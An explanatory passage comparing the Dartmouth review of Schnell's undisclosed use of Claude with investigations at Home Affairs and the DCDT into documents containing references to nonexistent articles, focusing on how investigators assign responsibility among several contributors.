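The Dartmouth committee examined only work on which Schnell was the sole or lead author. When he asked Claude to revise a paper and then submitted it under his own name, there was little doubt that he was responsible for disclosing Claude's role. In a government department, one official might ask a chatbot for help, another might paste the answer into the draft, and a manager might approve it without knowing where it came from. A chat log would show only who asked for help, so investigators would also need the successive drafts and the instructions that each person received.

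The alleged faults also differ. Beilock did not ask the committee whether Schnell's articles contained invented sources. Proper disclosure of AI use would have met the journal's requirement, but it would not have corrected the DCDT's references to nonexistent articles. Schnell's case is therefore a useful guide to investigating undisclosed AI use, but it offers little guidance on who should check a bibliography.

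Home Affairs is the closer match, since it had the same kind of fault, the same disciplinary rules and a document with many contributors. But its investigators may have had an easier job. If somebody added the whole reference list after the text was finished, investigators could look for the first version of the white paper that contains the list and ask who saved that version. The DCDT's investigators may have to trace each false reference separately.
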